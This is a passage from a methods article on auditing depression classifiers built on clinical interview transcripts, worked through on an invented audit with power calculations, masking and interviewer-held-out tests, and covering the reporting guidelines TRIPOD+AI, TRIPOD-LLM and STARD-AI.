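The meaning of the interval depends on what the team resamples. Kang and colleagues also drew 2,000 samples of participants, so their intervals show how much the scores might change with other people. Danylenko and Unold resampled the differences between 25 pairs of training runs. Their interval shows how consistent an effect is across runs, but it is less informative about other people because the runs shared most of their participants. Resampling individual turns would be worse than either, because it treats hundreds of turns from one person as independent evidence.

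The study by Kang and colleagues shows how little a small test set can establish. Adding timing to their text model changed 18 of the 45 test predictions, ten for the better and eight for the worse, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.81 for that split. Their own paired intervals for the improvement all included or touched zero, and they describe the ranking of their models as indicative.

### How many interviews would settle it

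Let d be the share of people about whom two models disagree and δ the difference in their accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level, the number of interviews needed is approximately

$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

In the audit, d is 16/200, or 0.08, and δ is 8/200, or 0.04. If those were the true values, the team would need about 390 interviews, and slightly more for the exact test. With 200, it had only about a 40% chance of a significant result. If the true difference in accuracy were 0.02 and the models still disagreed on 8% of people, the team would need nearly 1,600 interviews.

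On the 35 development interviews of DAIC-WOZ, the same rate of disagreement would produce about three disagreements. Even if all three favoured one model, p would be 0.25. The test needs at least six disagreements to reach p < 0.05, and with exactly six, all must favour the same model. The two graph networks of Burdisso and colleagues disagreed about seven people, so even a split of six to one (p = 0.125) would not have shown a significant difference between them.

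A team should do this calculation before the audit, taking d and δ from a pilot or an earlier study. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, a set of recommendations for cancer research, notes that researchers rarely calculate sample sizes for such models. If the required sample is too large to collect, the team can still run the comparison, but its plan should state that a non-significant result will be treated as unresolved. A result of p = 0.077, for example, is not evidence that the two models are equally good.

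### Edits, inspection and unfamiliar interviewers

Next the team masks every follow-up question about treatment and runs the trained models on the masked transcripts without retraining them. Each model receives only transcripts of people outside its training folds. Masking the treatment questions flips 31 of the 200 predictions, while masking other questions of similar length flips 7. Four predictions flip in both cases, so McNemar's test compares the 27 that flip only when the treatment questions are masked with the 3 that flip only when the other questions are masked. The p-value is below 0.0001, and the difference in flip rates is 12 percentage points, above the threshold of 5.

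With the follow-ups masked, the full model's macro-F1 falls to 0.71, the same as the participant-only model's, but the errors differ. The masked model finds only 26 depressed people and wrongly flags 7 controls, while the participant-only model finds 37 and wrongly flags 27. Without the follow-ups, the full model mostly predicts depression less often, rather than falling back on the patients' words.

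The model may still have a legitimate reason to use the follow-ups, since masking a question can make the reply hard to interpret. To test this, the team adds a treatment follow-up and the reply "no i never have" to the transcripts of 104 controls who were never asked one. The model changes its label to "depressed" for 17 of them, compared with three when the team adds a neutral question and reply instead. The treatment question itself must therefore cause most of these changes.

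The team then adds up the model's attribution scores for each type of question. The treatment follow-ups rank high, as expected, but so does a question about sick leave that the team hadn't listed. Masking that question flips nine predictions, while masking a matched question flips two. The team reports this result as exploratory because it chose the question after seeing how the model behaved on the same people. It doesn't train a probe for question type because the edits have already shown that predictions depend on the follow-ups.

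Finally, the team replaces the eight random cross-validation folds of 25 people with eight folds that each contain the 25 people who saw one interviewer. The training sets stay the same size, but the interviewer in each test fold is now new to the model. Macro-F1 drops from 0.84 to 0.66, with a paired interval for the drop of about 0.10 to 0.26. The participant-only model's macro-F1 drops from 0.71 to 0.69.

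The participant-only result makes it unlikely that differences between the interviewers' patients caused the full model's drop in performance. If some interviewers had seen people whose depression was harder to recognise, the participant-only model should have done worse too. With unfamiliar interviewers, the full model makes 57 errors and the participant-only model makes 53, so reading the interviewer's words no longer gives a visible advantage. Resampling participants understates the uncertainty, because there are only eight interviewers and a ninth might closely resemble one of them or none of them. The team should therefore also report the score for each interviewer.

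All three warnings now apply. It is still unclear why the follow-ups mean different things with different interviewers. The interviewers may follow up by different rules, or some may have read the referral notes and probed when they already expected depression. The transcripts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the clinics can ask the interviewers what they had read. Even if the full model had kept its 0.84 with unfamiliar interviewers, it would have needed a test under another protocol, because all eight interviewers used the same guide.

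### Other patterns of results

Real audits will often be less consistent than this one.

| Result | What it supports | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels score well above 0.50 | An error in the procedure | Fix it and discard the other results |
| Structure-only model matches the full model | Length or turn-taking may be enough | Correct for the question asked; use only the participant's timing |
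| Interviewer-only strong, masking flips many predictions | The full model relies on the questions | Test with unfamiliar interviewers and choose a remedy |
| Interviewer-only strong, masking changes nothing | The questions reveal the label, but this model may not need them | Mask all suspected cues together, including the replies |
| Interviewer-only weak, masking flips many predictions | The model interprets answers through the questions, or uses a cue that needs both speakers | Add follow-ups to controls; shuffle questions and answers |
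| Edits change nothing, score falls with unfamiliar interviewers | An unlisted cue, or different patients or transcription | Compare the participant-only model on the same split; inspect the model |
| No warning sign, but wide intervals | Very little | Report the question as unresolved or collect more interviews |

The fourth row is the easiest to misread. Suppose the interviewer-only model had still scored 0.80, but masking the follow-ups had flipped eight predictions, against seven for the random mask. These results would not establish whether the classifier is valid, because the 0.80 measures how well the interviewer's turns predict the label in these interviews, and the masking test covered only one model and one set of questions.

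The team would then mask the follow-ups, the replies to them and the question about sick leave together. If 30 predictions flipped, against eight for an equally large random mask, the model was probably getting the same information from several places. This result would still be ambiguous, since masking the replies also removes some of the patient's language. If the number stayed near eight, the team could reasonably treat these cues as unimportant for this model, repeat the edits on models from other training runs, and then test the classifier on unfamiliar interviewers. A clinic deciding whether to use the classifier should give the result on unfamiliar interviewers more weight than either of the first two.

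### What to do after a positive finding

The quickest remedy is to remove the interviewer's turns and retrain. In the invented audit, the retrained model makes 50 errors instead of 26 with familiar interviewers, and no additional errors with unfamiliar ones. Short answers lose their meaning without the questions. The replies also still reveal some of those questions, so the team has to audit the new model too.

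Standardising the questions deals with the cause of the shortcut. But it makes interviews longer, forces clinicians to ask some patients questions that don't apply to them (such as why they stopped a treatment they never started), and takes away clinicians' freedom to pursue what worries them. A workable compromise is to fix the questions in the first part of the interview, leave the second part open, and give the classifier only the first part. The 200 existing transcripts don't have this format, so the team would need new ones for training.

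The team can also keep the questions in the input and state that the classifier uses them as evidence. This is defensible when the same software always asks the questions by the same rules. With human interviewers, the team would have to report a score of 0.84 for these eight people and 0.66 for anyone else. If two of the eight were replaced each year, a quarter of the interviews would soon come from people whose questions the classifier handles badly. The clinics should also have interviewers record their own judgement after each interview, and check whether the classifier improves on it.

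Collecting new data takes the most work and is the only choice that could produce a better classifier. At 45 minutes each, 390 interviews take over 290 hours before transcription. The team can keep the new interviewers from seeing diagnoses, have each interviewer see both groups, and assign the follow-ups at random.

In this case the team should stop using the interviewer's turns now, because they don't visibly improve the results with new interviewers. Without those turns, the classifier finds 36 of 60 depressed people and wrongly flags 29 of 140 controls when the interviewer is new. This is probably too weak for screening, so the team would need new interviews anyway.

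### What reporting guidelines require

The main guideline for studies of this kind is TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of 27 items that Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published for clinical prediction models of every type. Several items bear on an audit like this one:

- how the researchers measured the predictors, and any steps to keep the people measuring them from knowing the outcome
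- a justification of the sample size
- how performance varied across clusters such as hospitals, if the researchers examined this
- differences in setting and predictors between the development and evaluation data
- performance with confidence intervals
- where to find the protocol and registration

For an interview classifier, the first item should arguably cover whether the interviewers knew the diagnosis, since their questions are part of the input. Interviewers also count as clusters, although the checklist's examples are hospitals and countries.

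The checklist doesn't require a team to look for shortcuts, and Collins and colleagues state that it does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. A team can satisfy the item on protocols by stating that it had none, and it must report variation across clusters only if it looked for any. The glossary requires that no participant appear in both training and evaluation data, but it doesn't mention interviewers. A report on the invented classifier could therefore have met every item while giving its score of 0.84 without an interviewer-only baseline.

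Later guidelines add requirements for particular kinds of study. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers models that researchers train, adapt or simply prompt. Researchers who follow it report how they preprocessed the text, how they designed the prompts, which data they used to design them, and results on pre-specified metrics. The data used for prompt design matter in an audit because a team that refines its prompts on the test interviews has in effect trained on them. Researchers must provide information about a protocol and registration only when they evaluate a model in a healthcare setting, so a study of archived transcripts is exempt from that requirement. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides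 a minimum set of reporting criteria for diagnostic accuracy studies.

The most specific advice on interviewer questions comes from Danylenko and Unold's review of DAIC-WOZ studies, which recommends that researchers state whether the model's input includes the interviewer's turns and justify using them. A single sentence about context could serve as a justification, so journals would do better to ask for the interviewer-only score, which requires one more training run. Even a firm requirement might not be enough. The systematic review *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found notably low adherence to TRIPOD and TRIPOD+AI, especially in the methods and results sections, with lower adherence in machine-learning studies than in those that used conventional statistics.
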